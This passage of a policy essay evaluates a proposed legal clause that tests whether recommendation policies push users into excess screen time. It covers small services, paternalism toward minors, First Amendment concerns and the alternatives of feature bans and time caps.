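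The Digital Services Act handles this by placing heavier duties on larger services, and the clause does the same with its minimum of one million monthly users. But a companion chatbot with 40,000 devoted users might be far more compulsive than a large video app. A regulator could pay to test small services itself or combine several that use the same model. Otherwise it would have to rely on cheaper evidence, such as scripted goodbyes.

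The clause deals better with products that people love. Suppose that users of a language-learning app want to practise for 30 minutes a day but manage only 10, and a new policy raises this to 25. Excess use rises by 15 minutes, from −20 to −5. Under a careless draft, this rise would count against the company, even though the app has helped people do what they intended. The clause therefore also requires excess use to be at least 10 minutes. A show that viewers want to keep watching would also pass, because their preferred use would rise along with their viewing.

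A popular product can still harm a minority. The clause lets the company change the policy only for people who set limits or show signs of trouble, as long as this brings the group's average down far enough. The company therefore doesn't have to spoil the feed for the 91% of users without disruption, which it might otherwise object to.

Adults may object that their viewing is nobody else's business. The clause accommodates this more than most rules would, since it measures adults against targets they set themselves. Adults can also return to the old policy after the company has lost, with a delay until the next day because a person choosing at midnight may be under the pressure that the test is about. For younger teenagers and children, the clause is openly paternalistic. It does not use their stated targets, which may not be settled yet, and relies on disruption alone.

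### Is it clear enough, and is it constitutional?

Using numbers in the test resolves much of the complaint about vagueness. A company can run the experiment itself before the regulator does, and it has six months to change the policy before it pays any penalty. This is fairer to companies but weakens deterrence, because a company could wait until the regulator catches it before changing anything. "Substantially disrupts" and "reasonable cost" still need interpretation. Courts interpret such phrases routinely, but companies would be right to demand a published interview guide that defines how much lost sleep counts.

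The First Amendment is a more serious threat in the United States. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the legal scholar Daphne Keller concludes that many ways of regulating amplification face serious constitutional hurdles, but that a few with content-neutral goals may be possible. The clause is content-neutral because it applies based on minutes and disruption, whatever the clips were about. An experiment would also give the state better evidence than it has for most existing laws.

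Shifting the burden of proof to the company could still raise a free speech problem. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court rejected a California rule that made taxpayers prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government before they could claim a tax exemption. A court that treats a ranking as the company's speech may likewise object to making the company justify it. A cautious legislature could keep the burden on the regulator throughout and require the company only to hand over its costs and user ratings. The regulator would have more to prove, but it could often still win with the experiment's results and the company's documents.

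### Why not ban the features or cap the time?

Both would be much simpler. An inspector can see in a minute whether autoplay is on, whereas enforcing the clause takes three months of logs, a 12-week test, a hearing, up to six months for changes and a second test. A user who was fifteen at the start could be nearly seventeen when the process ends. A ban can also be very effective. In the invented example above, banning autoplay would have cut the policy's effect from 20 minutes to 5 without anyone having to measure that effect.

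But a company can retrain its policy after a ban. If the app loses autoplay, training on watch time will favour clips that make people tap for the next one, and the 5 minutes may rise again. The ban would also apply to services where autoplay does no harm, such as music apps.

A time cap fits the problem worse. The average user in the worked case watches for 90 minutes a day, 30 more than she wants, and the general two-hour limit in Meta's settlement would never stop her. Lowering the cap to 60 minutes would help her but also cut off people who are happy to watch for longer. A cap does limit the damage in the most extreme cases, whatever their cause.

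For children, a legislature could combine the approaches by requiring autoplay and night-time notifications to be off by default, and letting a company restore them once it has passed a test with them on. The company would then want to run the experiment quickly, but it would also want to keep it small, because small experiments seldom detect an effect. To earn the exemption, the company should therefore have to show that the upper end of the interval for disruption is below 2 points, rather than merely fail to find disruption. With about 2,200 users in each group, a harmless policy would have an 80% chance of meeting that standard.
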